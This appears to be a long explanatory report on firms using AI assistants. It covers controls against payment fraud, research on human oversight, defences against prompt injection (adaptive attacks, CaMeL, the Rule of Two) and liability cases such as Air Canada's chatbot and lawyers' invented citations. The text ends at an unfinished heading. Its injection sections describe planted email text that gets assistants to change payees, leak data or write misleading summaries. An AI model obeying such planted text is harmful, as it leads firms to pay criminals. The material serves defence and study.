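Firms had controls against payment fraud long before they had AI assistants, and attackers keep testing those controls. In a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), an American body for corporate finance staff, 74% of organisations reported business email compromise in 2025, up from 63% the year before, according to Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026). The cases in AFP's *The 2026 Payments Fraud Outlook* (2026) involve familiar processes and small lapses in verification. Good measurements of how many frauds each control stops are hard to find, though there are some for payee-name checks.

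In a **call-back**, someone confirms the new account number by phoning the supplier on a number the firm already had. This fails if the clerk takes the phone number from the assistant's draft, where it may come from the fraudulent email, or if the assistant can edit the supplier's contact details. It also fails if the assistant fills in the box saying that someone made the call. The caller should record the time, the phone number and the name of whoever answered. Asking the supplier to read out the new account number also helps, because a busy person may agree to a number the clerk reads to them.

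Checking with an independent source can take very little effort. AFP's *From BEC to Deepfakes* (2026) describes an employee who received an urgent payment request in their boss's name while the boss was sitting next to them.

**Separation of duties** means that one person, such as a clerk, requests a change and another, such as a manager, approves it. This makes it harder for a dishonest employee to act alone, even when both people use an assistant. But if the manager sees only a form that the assistant drafted, the manager relies on the same information as the clerk, despite their separate logins. A firm can fix this at little cost by having the manager make the verification call instead of the clerk, or by requiring the manager to open the call record before approving.

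**Matching the invoice to the order and delivery record** means the firm pays only if it ordered the goods, received them and was charged the agreed amount. This should stop an invoice for goods that nobody ordered. It won't catch a changed account number on a genuine invoice, because the goods, quantities and price all match. The check is also weaker if an assistant reads the three documents and reports that they agree, since text in the invoice could influence that report. Ordinary software can compare the figures directly, using an order from the purchasing system and a delivery record from the warehouse. The assistant shouldn't be able to create or edit either record.

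In a **payee-name check**, the bank compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. Britain's version, Confirmation of Payee, runs when someone starts a payment, as the Payment Systems Regulator's *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025) explains. Over 320 organisations offer it, according to the regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*.

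The check compares the name entered on the payment form with the account name held by the receiving bank. Neither the email nor the assistant can change the bank's record, but an attacker may control the name on the form. Suppose the email says that a "finance partner" now collects the supplier's payments, and gives the partner's name and account number. If the assistant copies both into the form, the bank will report a match. The clerk should instead enter the supplier's legal name from the contract and stop if the bank reports a mismatch. A criminal might still pass the check by opening an account in a similar name.

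Name checks appear to reduce fraud, but the evidence is fairly weak. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) found "some evidence" that the checks had slowed the growth of some scams and reduced the fraudulent money reaching banks that used them. It also found fewer accidental payments to the wrong account. The trade publication Vixio cautions that name checks alone won't prevent fraud.

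A later and larger fall in British fraud is not good evidence for name checks. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) examined scams in which victims were tricked into sending money themselves. In the year after October 2024, when banks had to start reimbursing victims, the monthly value of these scams was about 21% lower than in 2023. Name checks had begun years earlier, and the evaluation doesn't separate their effect from that of other bank controls. It also covers individuals, charities and very small firms, so the result may not apply to a company with its own accounts department.

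### Hiring, purchasing and customer service

The same principle applies to other decisions, although the checks below are applications of it and not procedures that researchers have tested.

In hiring, the university or professional body that awarded a qualification can confirm it. The recruiter should find its contact details independently, because an applicant who invents a degree can also supply a fake phone number for the registrar. This check exposes false claims on the shortlist, but it doesn't help an honest applicant whom the assistant ranked too low. To find such applicants, the recruiter has to read some rejected applications directly. If 200 people apply and the assistant shortlists ten, reading 19 of the other 190 at random might reveal that the ranking is generally poor, but it has only a 10% chance of including a single displaced applicant.

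In purchasing, a good source is an existing customer the buyer found without the supplier's help. A supplier's own list of references may be truthful and still leave out every dissatisfied customer. The buyer should ask that customer about the requirements that would rule the product out if it didn't meet them.

In customer service, the firm can check a refund claim against its own order and payment records. A customer's message may say that the goods never arrived and that a colleague has already approved a refund, while the order record shows a delivery and no approval. The employee should open the record directly instead of asking the assistant what it contains. The check only works if the assistant can't edit the record.

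A ten-minute call is often too expensive for checking a small refund. At £30 an hour, the call costs £5, so checking £20 refunds this way saves money only if more than one claim in four is false, even if the calls catch every false claim. Looking up an order takes seconds, and a firm can keep the longer checks for large refunds.

### Forming a judgement first

A firm that only tells staff to "review" an assistant's work may lose the benefit of using the assistant. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people asked to oversee an AI system that graded tests mostly regraded the tests themselves, which used up the time the system should have saved. Researchers have therefore looked for more limited ways to keep reviewers attentive.

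One check is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the assistant's. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested this with 130 people and two well-known puzzles that tend to prompt a wrong first answer. People without AI help got 33.0% right, and those who could consult ChatGPT immediately got 48.8%. Those who could first try the puzzle alone and then consult ChatGPT got 66.7%.

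But ChatGPT's prepared answers were always correct. People who tried the puzzle first used about twice as many of the available prompts, so they may have done better because they relied on the AI more. That reliance could do harm if an attacker had manipulated the answers. The paper doesn't report any added time, although answering each puzzle twice presumably takes longer.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The AI's accuracy fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own.

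In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw it first. With only 24 people in each group, that difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that judging first helps. The accuracy of the judge-first group's initial judgements had stayed about the same throughout, so some of them were abandoning correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only 12.5% of all participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked directly. Schlicker and colleagues note that judging first takes extra time but didn't measure how much.

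Earlier results are also mixed. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research in which committing to an answer first reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. They also cite a study of 373 people in which three such measures failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Asking reviewers questions about the assistant's work has similarly uncertain benefits. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some first had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider how changing a step would affect the result, and some did both. The abstract reports that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. The difference was statistically significant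 compared with the question about changing a step, but not compared with ordinary review without questions. In one adjusted analysis, the question about assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than ordinary review. Reported mental effort didn't differ between the groups.

Before reading the summary, a clerk can open the supplier's record and write down the bank details and phone number, because the clerk can't judge an account number just by thinking about it. The record is independent of the summary, so a different account number in the summary is a reason to call the supplier. Reading the original material first serves a similar purpose in a purchasing decision, as the order effect in Wang and colleagues' shopping experiment suggests.

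### Showing the source beside each claim

A firm can make the original text easier to check instead of asking people to think harder. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants could check each answer against the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched it, or another AI system's explanation.

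| Checked against | Time per answer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 9% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns are estimates based on the paper's overall rates of accuracy and acceptance. The paragraphs saved about 13 seconds per answer without a clear loss of accuracy. The explanation saved more time, but people who used it missed most of the errors. The comparison puts AI explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. An attacker who controls an assistant's explanation could also make it justify a wrong answer.

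At 33 seconds each, checking 1,000 summaries would take about nine hours a year, far less than the 167 hours of phone calls. But this check can't replace the calls, because when an email is false, both the summary and the passage it's checked against are false. The full article also seemed to work better than the paragraphs for answers that combined several facts, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. A summary of a long email thread is probably more like those answers than like a single place name.

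These catch rates may also be too high for an office, because the researchers excluded work by people who appeared not to have used the material, and office workers can ignore it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which people rarely clicked on source links. In a test of *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool that shows the evidence for each claim, 26 researchers trusted the AI's text less than they did with ordinary citations but edited it in much the same way, partly because of time pressure and a slow, complicated interface.

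A better display can reduce the work of checking. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the supporting facts cut the time 63 students needed to check an answer by nearly 25%, to about 47 seconds. But readers still have to decide whether a highlighted passage supports the claim. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) points out that ordinary citations don't show which parts of a summary are most likely to be wrong.

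### Planting test cases

Staff who rarely see a fraud may stop looking for one. A firm can counter this by planting false requests and recording whether anyone stops them. With five real frauds a year, a clerk who handles every request sees one about every ten weeks. Adding 20 planted requests a year would raise that to about one every two weeks. The calls for those requests would take just over three hours a year, plus preparation time.

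No good experiment seems to have tested whether this makes people better at reviewing an assistant's work. *The extended hollowed mind*, an article on knowledge and AI, proposes that future research measure how often people correct planted errors and how long they spend checking. The nearest evidence comes from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial figures in 40 drafts. When the researchers told it that the error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%, it looked up 7.2 fewer figures on average. People might respond the same way to a low error rate, but this experiment can't show that they do.

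Test cases are easier to justify as a way to measure the firm's own procedure. If staff stop 15 of 20 planted requests, the best estimate of the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is much better than assuming that someone made a call for every completed form. The tests should include false emails as well as altered summaries, and the firm must be able to cancel any test request staff approve before the payment system acts on it.

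## Which software designs limit what an outsider's text can do?

Phoning a supplier to check a request works whatever the assistant has written, but a firm can't make a call about every email. It can also choose software that limits what an outsider's text can do. Some defences try to make the model ignore planted instructions. Others assume an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so they restrict what can happen afterwards.

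### Training, filters and marked text

Developers can train a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them. They can add a filter, usually a smaller model that classifies each incoming text as safe or unsafe. They can also mark which text comes from outside and tell the model to treat it only as information.

Many of these defences stopped nearly every attack when their designers tested them on fixed lists. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of them with methods that adapted to each defence, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Typically, a program wrote an attack, tried it on the defended system and used the response to write a better one.

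Several of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel and office tasks while reading planted instructions. Marking text and repeating the user's request after the outside material had each kept the success rate of fixed attacks as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks beat both defenses more than 95% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed over 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while contest participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

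Unlike a stranger emailing a firm, these attackers could try repeatedly, and the program attacking the filters received feedback on how suspicious each attempt had looked. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and deliberately ignored the resources this took. But a criminal can buy the same assistant as the firm and practise on it in private. The researchers acknowledge that filters remain useful against careless attackers, and most of the planted texts found on public websites have been crude.

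Newer models resist attacks better but are still not safe. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it up to 150 times, and 66% at the largest budget. The attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, helped by a stored record of strategies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that on one small, weaker model, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

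A check in ordinary code can stop attacks that the model does not. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine set-ups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that worked used a program to check each answer before the user received it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a program can search for a known password, but it has no list of every false statement an attacker might plant. False account numbers are a partial exception, since a program could compare any account number in a summary with the supplier's record and flag a difference.

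Training a model to ignore attacks can make it worse at reporting them. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two models to summarise emails containing 4,300 planted instructions and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent any of the emails the attackers wanted. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 89.8% of the attacks, while SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injection, flagged only 54.6%. A clerk using SecAlign would often get a summary with no warning of an attempted attack.

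### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, proposed a design called CaMeL in 2025 that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Suppose the clerk asks for the supplier's bank details to match its latest email. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the clerk's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the new account number and updates the supplier's record.
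2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. To extract the number, it gives the email to a separate reading model that has no tools. An attacker may fool this model, but all it can do is return an answer.
3. The interpreter labels the answer as coming from an outside email. Anything the program derives from the answer inherits the label. The planning model never sees the number, because its program refers to it only by a name such as "account".
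4. Before the program updates the record, the interpreter compares the label with the firm's rules. If they forbid taking bank details from outside email, the update stops.

The planning model finishes its program before any model reads the email. If the email contains an instruction to send out the payroll file, nothing happens, because no line of the program sends a file. The email can still supply a false account number for an action the clerk did request, which is why CaMeL also needs the labels. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an email alters a recipient's address and the interpreter blocks the attack before anything is sent.

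A CaMeL label records where a value came from and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, the word Hardy used for his solution to the compiler problem. CaMeL's rules apply to one action at a time. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL has no language for rules about a whole run, so a firm couldn't easily require, for example, that the system eventually notify the supplier's old contact after every change of account.

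### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares designs that limit what an outsider's text can do. One of them, CaMeL, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it covers succeeded. CaMeL also processed about 2.8 times as much text, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

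A later test found a much larger drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each with two models. CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other when its rules were switched off, but only 37.5% with either model when they were on.

The rules blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But only five of 622 attacks succeeded with the rules off, so separating the planner from the reader was enough to stop nearly all of them. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that a program written for the user's request would never include. The rules matter for the rest, where the attacker exploits an action the user asked for, for example by putting a false account number in a genuine update.

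Garby and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and a test of 16 tasks has a wide margin of error. Banking is also a hard case, because several tasks ask the agent to read a file and then make a payment based on it. A careful firm wouldn't want an agent to finish some of the lost tasks alone. The 37.5% figure is therefore more relevant to an accounts department than to an assistant that mostly arranges meetings.

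No one has tested these designs as hard as Nasr and colleagues tested the filters. Narisetty and colleagues made a start with Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions. They attacked a small model in three kinds of simulated work. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

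The researchers, whose company builds such defences, concede that their attack may have been weak. There is still good reason to expect rules in ordinary code to hold up better than filters, because rewording an attack doesn't change how a program compares a label with a rule. An attacker has to find an action the rules allow, or a mistake in the program.

Garby and colleagues found mistakes in how CaMeL labels secret data. In one example, a program sends an email only if a variable is "true". The variable starts as true, and the program changes it to false if the customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that line, so CaMeL never labels the variable "secret" and the email goes out. The attacker can infer from the email that the balance is high.

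### Six design patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL is one of a family of designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | What it forbids | Useful work it gives up |
|---|---|---|
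| Action selector | The model sees the results of its actions | Anything that requires reading a document |
| Plan, then execute | Outside text changes the list of actions | Tasks where the next step depends on what a document says |
| Map-reduce | One document affects how the model reads another | Comparisons that need several full texts together |
| Dual model | The model with tools reads outside text | Tasks where outside text has to supply new instructions |
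| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | Outside text changes the program | Tasks the planner can't write out in advance |
| Context minimisation | The user's own wording affects the final answer | Replies that respond to details of the request |

Map-reduce suits screening job applications. A separate copy of the model reads each CV and returns only fixed fields, such as years of experience or a score, and ordinary code then sorts the results. An applicant who hides instructions in their CV can still raise their own score, much as they could by lying in the visible text, but can't make the model mark down everyone who worked for a certain company. The recruiter can't get free-text comparisons of candidates, because one model would have to read several CVs together.

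The "plan, then execute" design only partly limits what an outsider's text can do. If a user asks an assistant to email today's calendar to the boss, text planted in a calendar entry can't add a second recipient or trigger another email, but it can still change what the boss reads.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

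- It processes text from people it has no reason to trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. An assistant that reads outside email and edits supplier records has all three. The firm could let it read only messages from trusted senders, but an attacker could still reach it from a supplier's hijacked mailbox. The firm could block its access to supplier records, which would make it useless to the accounts department. Or the firm could have a clerk approve each change, though the clerk may do so without checking.

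The rule fits some work badly. Meta mentions background processes in which stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective. An agent that handles invoices overnight might be one. The third property is also easy to overlook. EchoLeak, for example, got data out of Copilot through an image, so a firm has to apply the rule to the whole product, including the screen that displays the answers.

### Following the account number to the payment system

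In the supplier example, an outsider's account number seemed better supported each time someone passed it on. Provenance tracking prevents this by keeping the original source attached. Suppose the firm decides that an account number from an email can't reach the payment system without a check against another source, here a phone call:

| Item | Source on its label | What the firm may use it for |
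|---|---|---|
| Account number in the email | Outside sender | Comparison only |
| The same number in the assistant's draft | Outside sender | Comparison only |
| Phone number in the email | Outside sender | Nothing |
| Phone number in the supplier's record | The firm | Calling the supplier |
| Account number the supplier reads out on that call | Supplier, by phone | Payment |

The draft is no more trustworthy for being tidy or for having passed through the assistant. When the software stops the update, an employee calls the supplier and enters the number the supplier gives. If it differs from the number in the email, the firm has found either a fraud or a typing error before paying anyone. The label doesn't show whether a change is genuine, so the rule delays both genuine and false changes until someone has called.

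The protection fails if the label gets lost. A clerk who copies the number from a summary into the payment form by hand loses the label, because the form records only that an employee typed a number. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of these systems trust whatever the user enters, so the labels are wrong from the start if someone tricks the user into pasting outside text. They add that FIDES, a similar system, treats a value with a missing label as trusted. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes FIDES as labelling data for both secrecy and trustworthiness, so a missing label can compromise either one.

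Software can also drop a label by accident, much as the summary left out "the sender says." Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserted an outside value into a longer text, CaMeL treated the result as trusted.

Firms may also remove labels on purpose, because some genuine tasks depend on outside text. Garby and colleagues let their agent declare, before it read anything, that it would accept a particular outside value. This helped it complete more tasks, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a text file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without permission to accept outside values, the agent blocked the attack, but it couldn't have followed a genuine file either. CaMeL's designers exclude the same case from what they claim to prevent. This is essentially the supplier example, because the user has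 decided in advance to believe a document.

For this reason, the rule belongs in the payment system as well as in the assistant. If the payment system requires a record of the call for every new account number, the check applies whether the number arrived with its label, arrived without one, or was typed in by a clerk.

### Protecting actions and protecting beliefs

All of these designs restrict what an agent does. An assistant may follow every rule and still give the clerk a false summary, because writing summaries is permitted. The clerk then believes the summary and pays, using their own access, which the rules don't restrict.

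In CaMeL, the summary even comes from the more exposed of the two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model can't read the email, so it leaves summarising to the reading model. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers expressly did not aim to prevent misleading summaries, and that this gap will grow as people act on more text from agents. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also lists manipulated output among the obstacles to using CaMeL in large firms.

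Meta likewise says that its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response, which it classes among the "lower consequence" results of an injection. That description is fair for a wrong restaurant recommendation, but not for an answer that leads an employee to pay £50,000 to a criminal.

Some of the same techniques could still make summaries safer. For example, a separate copy of the model could summarise each email, and ordinary code could list the results under each sender's name. A marketing email could then not hide another sender's deadline, as one did in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, because the copy that reads it could not affect the rest of the list. The false password warning in Gmail would still appear, but as part of an office chair supplier's message, where it would look odd.

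Under this arrangement, an assistant can't do some of what people want. To answer "What is the current status of Project A?", a model has to combine several emails, and any one of them could distort the whole answer. No arrangement helps when a single email contains a lie and the assistant reports it accurately.

### Quotations and source labels

A lie does less harm if the reader can see who told it. Ordinary code can print the sender's address beside each claim, using the email system's own record. This is safer than having the assistant write "the sender says", because an attacker who controls the assistant's wording could make it leave the phrase out. The address won't show whether the sender's mailbox was hijacked, but it does show that the claim came from an email and not from the firm.

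Such labels are informative only if the model reads the sources separately. When a model reads 30 emails together, any of them might have affected any sentence, so a cautious system must label the whole summary untrusted if even one email came from outside. Garby and colleagues' system treats conversations this way. In an office where most summaries include some outside email, most would carry the warning, and staff would probably stop reading it.

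Quotations are more precise. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the email and are visible to a human reader. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider having a shopping assistant quote customer reviews for every advantage and drawback it mentions, but they see several weaknesses. The shopper has to read the quotations and perhaps count them, because one reviewer's complaint may look like a common problem. Quotations can support what the assistant says about a product but may not explain why it left another one out. People who write fake reviews can also learn which kinds of sentence the assistant tends to quote.

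The same problem of omission affects an assistant that answers questions about a medicine by showing passages from its leaflet. Every word is genuine, but someone who manipulates the search could stop the assistant from showing the passage on who shouldn't take the medicine.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reason about these designs but don't test them on readers. In the experiments described earlier, matching paragraphs helped people catch errors, though those paragraphs were honest, and "Sponsored" labels didn't clearly change what shoppers bought. A label is likely to be more useful if it includes what the clerk should do. For example, "Account number from an outside email: call the supplier before using" includes a check that the clerk would have to think of if the label were only "Source: email".

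### What vendors and Britain's cyber agency advise

The advice from large organisations has moved towards limiting damage. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that firms should rely mainly on safeguards outside the model, because injection may never be fully preventable. He recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A supplier can't edit the firm's payment records, so an assistant that has just read the supplier's email shouldn't be able to either.

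He considers marking outside text worthwhile because it makes attacks harder. He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always use different words, and against products that claim to "stop" injection. If a firm can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. He also suggests keeping enough records to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. An attacker who is still refining a method may cause a run of failed actions that reveals the attempt. An attack that only changes a summary causes no failed actions, but the records would let an investigator compare the summary with the email.

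Microsoft advises firms to treat agents as privileged applications, with their own identities, narrow permissions and continuous oversight. Agents built in its Copilot Studio work from predefined actions and can't gain new ones unless someone republishes the agent. Administrators can also switch these agents off. Google tells users in its help pages to heed its warnings and to be careful with files and links from people they don't know.

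Most of this advice concerns what agents can reach and do. Microsoft matches its products to the ten risks on OWASP's list, including human-agent trust exploitation, in which an agent misleads an employee into approving something. For that risk, it offers controls that prevent leaks of sensitive data and detect risky or non-compliant interactions. If a finance employee approves a payment because the assistant says it has verified the supplier, preventing leaks would not help, and detection would help only if the system recognised that ordinary-looking answer as risky.

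## Who is responsible when a decision rests on a wrong summary or draft?

Suppose the firm in the supplier example lacks these controls and pays £50,000 to a criminal. People who ask who was responsible may mean who caused the loss, whose job it was to check, or who has to pay, and these can be three different parties.

### Cause, duty and payment in the supplier example

| Party | Part in causing the loss | Duty to check | Who is likely to pay |
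|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Wrote the false email | None | Owes all of it, if anyone can find them |
| Clerk | Passed the claim on | Whatever the firm's procedure assigned | Rarely pays, but may lose the job |
| Manager | Approved the change | Whatever the firm's procedure assigned | Rarely pays, but may lose the job |
| Firm | Chose the assistant and the procedure | To decide who calls the supplier | Usually most or all of it |
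| Bank | Carried out the payment | Depends on the country | Often nothing |
| Assistant's vendor | None if the summary was accurate | To build a reasonably safe product | Depends on the contract, often little |

If the firm's procedure requires the clerk to phone the supplier and the clerk doesn't, the clerk has failed to do a specific job. If it requires only that someone "verify" the change, the firm hasn't made clear whether the clerk or the manager must do it, so it has poor grounds for dismissing either of them.

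Whether the vendor is responsible depends on how the attack worked. A vendor whose assistant accurately summarised a false email did nothing wrong. If hidden text in another email made the assistant change the account number, the product contributed to the loss. To hold the vendor responsible, the firm would still have to prove from its records that this happened and show that the vendor had broken a promise or a legal duty.

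The firm may also still owe the supplier the £50,000, though it could dispute that if the false email came from the supplier's hijacked mailbox.

### Air Canada and its chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

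In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was responsible for everything on the website. He also found that Moffatt didn't have to check one page against another, since a customer has no reason to know which is accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

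The Air Canada decision supports customers who rely on what a company's assistant tells them, though other courts don't have to follow it. It doesn't settle who should pay within the company or whether the chatbot's supplier should contribute. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot.

The tribunal also found that Air Canada had been negligent, because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. If an outsider had manipulated a company's assistant, the company could argue that it had taken reasonable care and the attack had succeeded anyway. That defence would be weak if the company had ignored well-known protections.

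A customer who paid a criminal because of a false account number in a clerk's AI-drafted reply could argue, much as Moffatt did, that they relied on a message from the firm. But the reliance has to be reasonable, and a court might decide that anyone who receives new bank details by email should phone to confirm them.

### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Courts have dealt much more often with lawyers whose filings contained AI errors, such as invented cases and quotations. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected 1,600 examples from 35 countries, 1,116 of them from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

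A Chicago case involved handoffs much like those in the supplier example. The law firm Goldberg Segalla was defending the city's housing authority against families whose children had been exposed to lead paint. One of the firm's partners used ChatGPT to help write a motion, which cited an Illinois Supreme Court decision that didn't exist. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* reports that she knew other partners would review her work. The lead lawyer, who signed the motion, didn't think his final review included checking the cases.

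According to a Chicago Tribune report quoted by Above the Law, three other lawyers at the firm, including the lead lawyer, reviewed the draft, and so did the client's in-house counsel. At least five lawyers handled the document before the opposing side discovered that the case was fictitious. Accounts of the firm's policy differ, but either version depended on the drafter following it. Mondaq says the firm required lawyers to review AI output meticulously, while the Tribune says it banned AI.

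ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit* reports that the judge ordered the lead lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500, or 83% of the total. He didn't sanction the drafter, who had introduced the error. Beecher Local's *Judge* (2025) explains that the firm had already fired her and that she had suffered professionally over fake citations in other cases.

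These amounts also reflect the lawyers' conduct after the mistake was discovered, which the judge considered more serious than the mistake itself. The lead lawyer had told the court that the motion contained only one false citation, but the other side then found 14 more misrepresented cases.

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) deals more directly with delegation. A lawyer had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's legal AI product, to produce a first draft of an appeal. He spent six hours adding to the draft but didn't properly check its legal sources. The draft cited real cases, but it included three invented quotations and misdescribed two rulings. The court held that he couldn't leave the supervision of AI-generated work to staff. It refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him and referred him for possible discipline. His client, who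 was not at fault, had to wait longer for a decision.

Clients can lose a case over their lawyer's false citations. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. After he filed more false citations despite a warning, the judge entered a default judgment against his client. The court later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

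A successful check can also be wasted at the next handoff. In a Louisiana case reported by The Straits Times, a law clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The filing contained seven false or misrepresented quotations, and he was fined $1,000.

American courts have been fairly consistent that checking is the lawyer's job. In another Sixth Circuit case, the court ordered two lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus the other side's legal fees and double costs, over false citations, though it did not expressly find that AI had produced them. According to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026), the court emphasised that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation, however it was generated.

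That rule would presumably apply even if an outsider had planted the false citation, although the lawyer might receive a lighter penalty. But the rule comes from lawyers' professional duties to the court, which an accounts clerk doesn't have. A lawyer can also usually look up whether a case exists, while a clerk has no public database that shows who owns a supplier's account.

### Deloitte's partial refund

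In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its compliance rules for welfare recipients. The following August, a journalist told the department that the final report cited books that didn't exist. The books' supposed author had confirmed this.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025). Near the end of the project, its staff had used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In October, however, Deloitte (2025) apologised that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The apology suggests that the proper review never took place, but both accounts could be true if staff reviewed the output without following Deloitte's rules.

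The client had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. According to correspondence published by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), when Deloitte first apologised, it didn't tell the department that AI had caused the citation errors. The department asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back because that payment depended on a report of professional quality and Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte made a partial refund but stood by its findings and recommendations.

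No court ruled on the dispute, so it doesn't settle what the client could have recovered if it had made an expensive decision based on a false citation. The dispute does show that a client has some leverage when it ties payment to the quality of the work.

None of these cases, from Air Canada to Deloitte, involved an outside attacker. No court seems to have ruled yet on who bears the loss when someone manipulates a firm's assistant.

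### When an employee authorises a payment to a criminal

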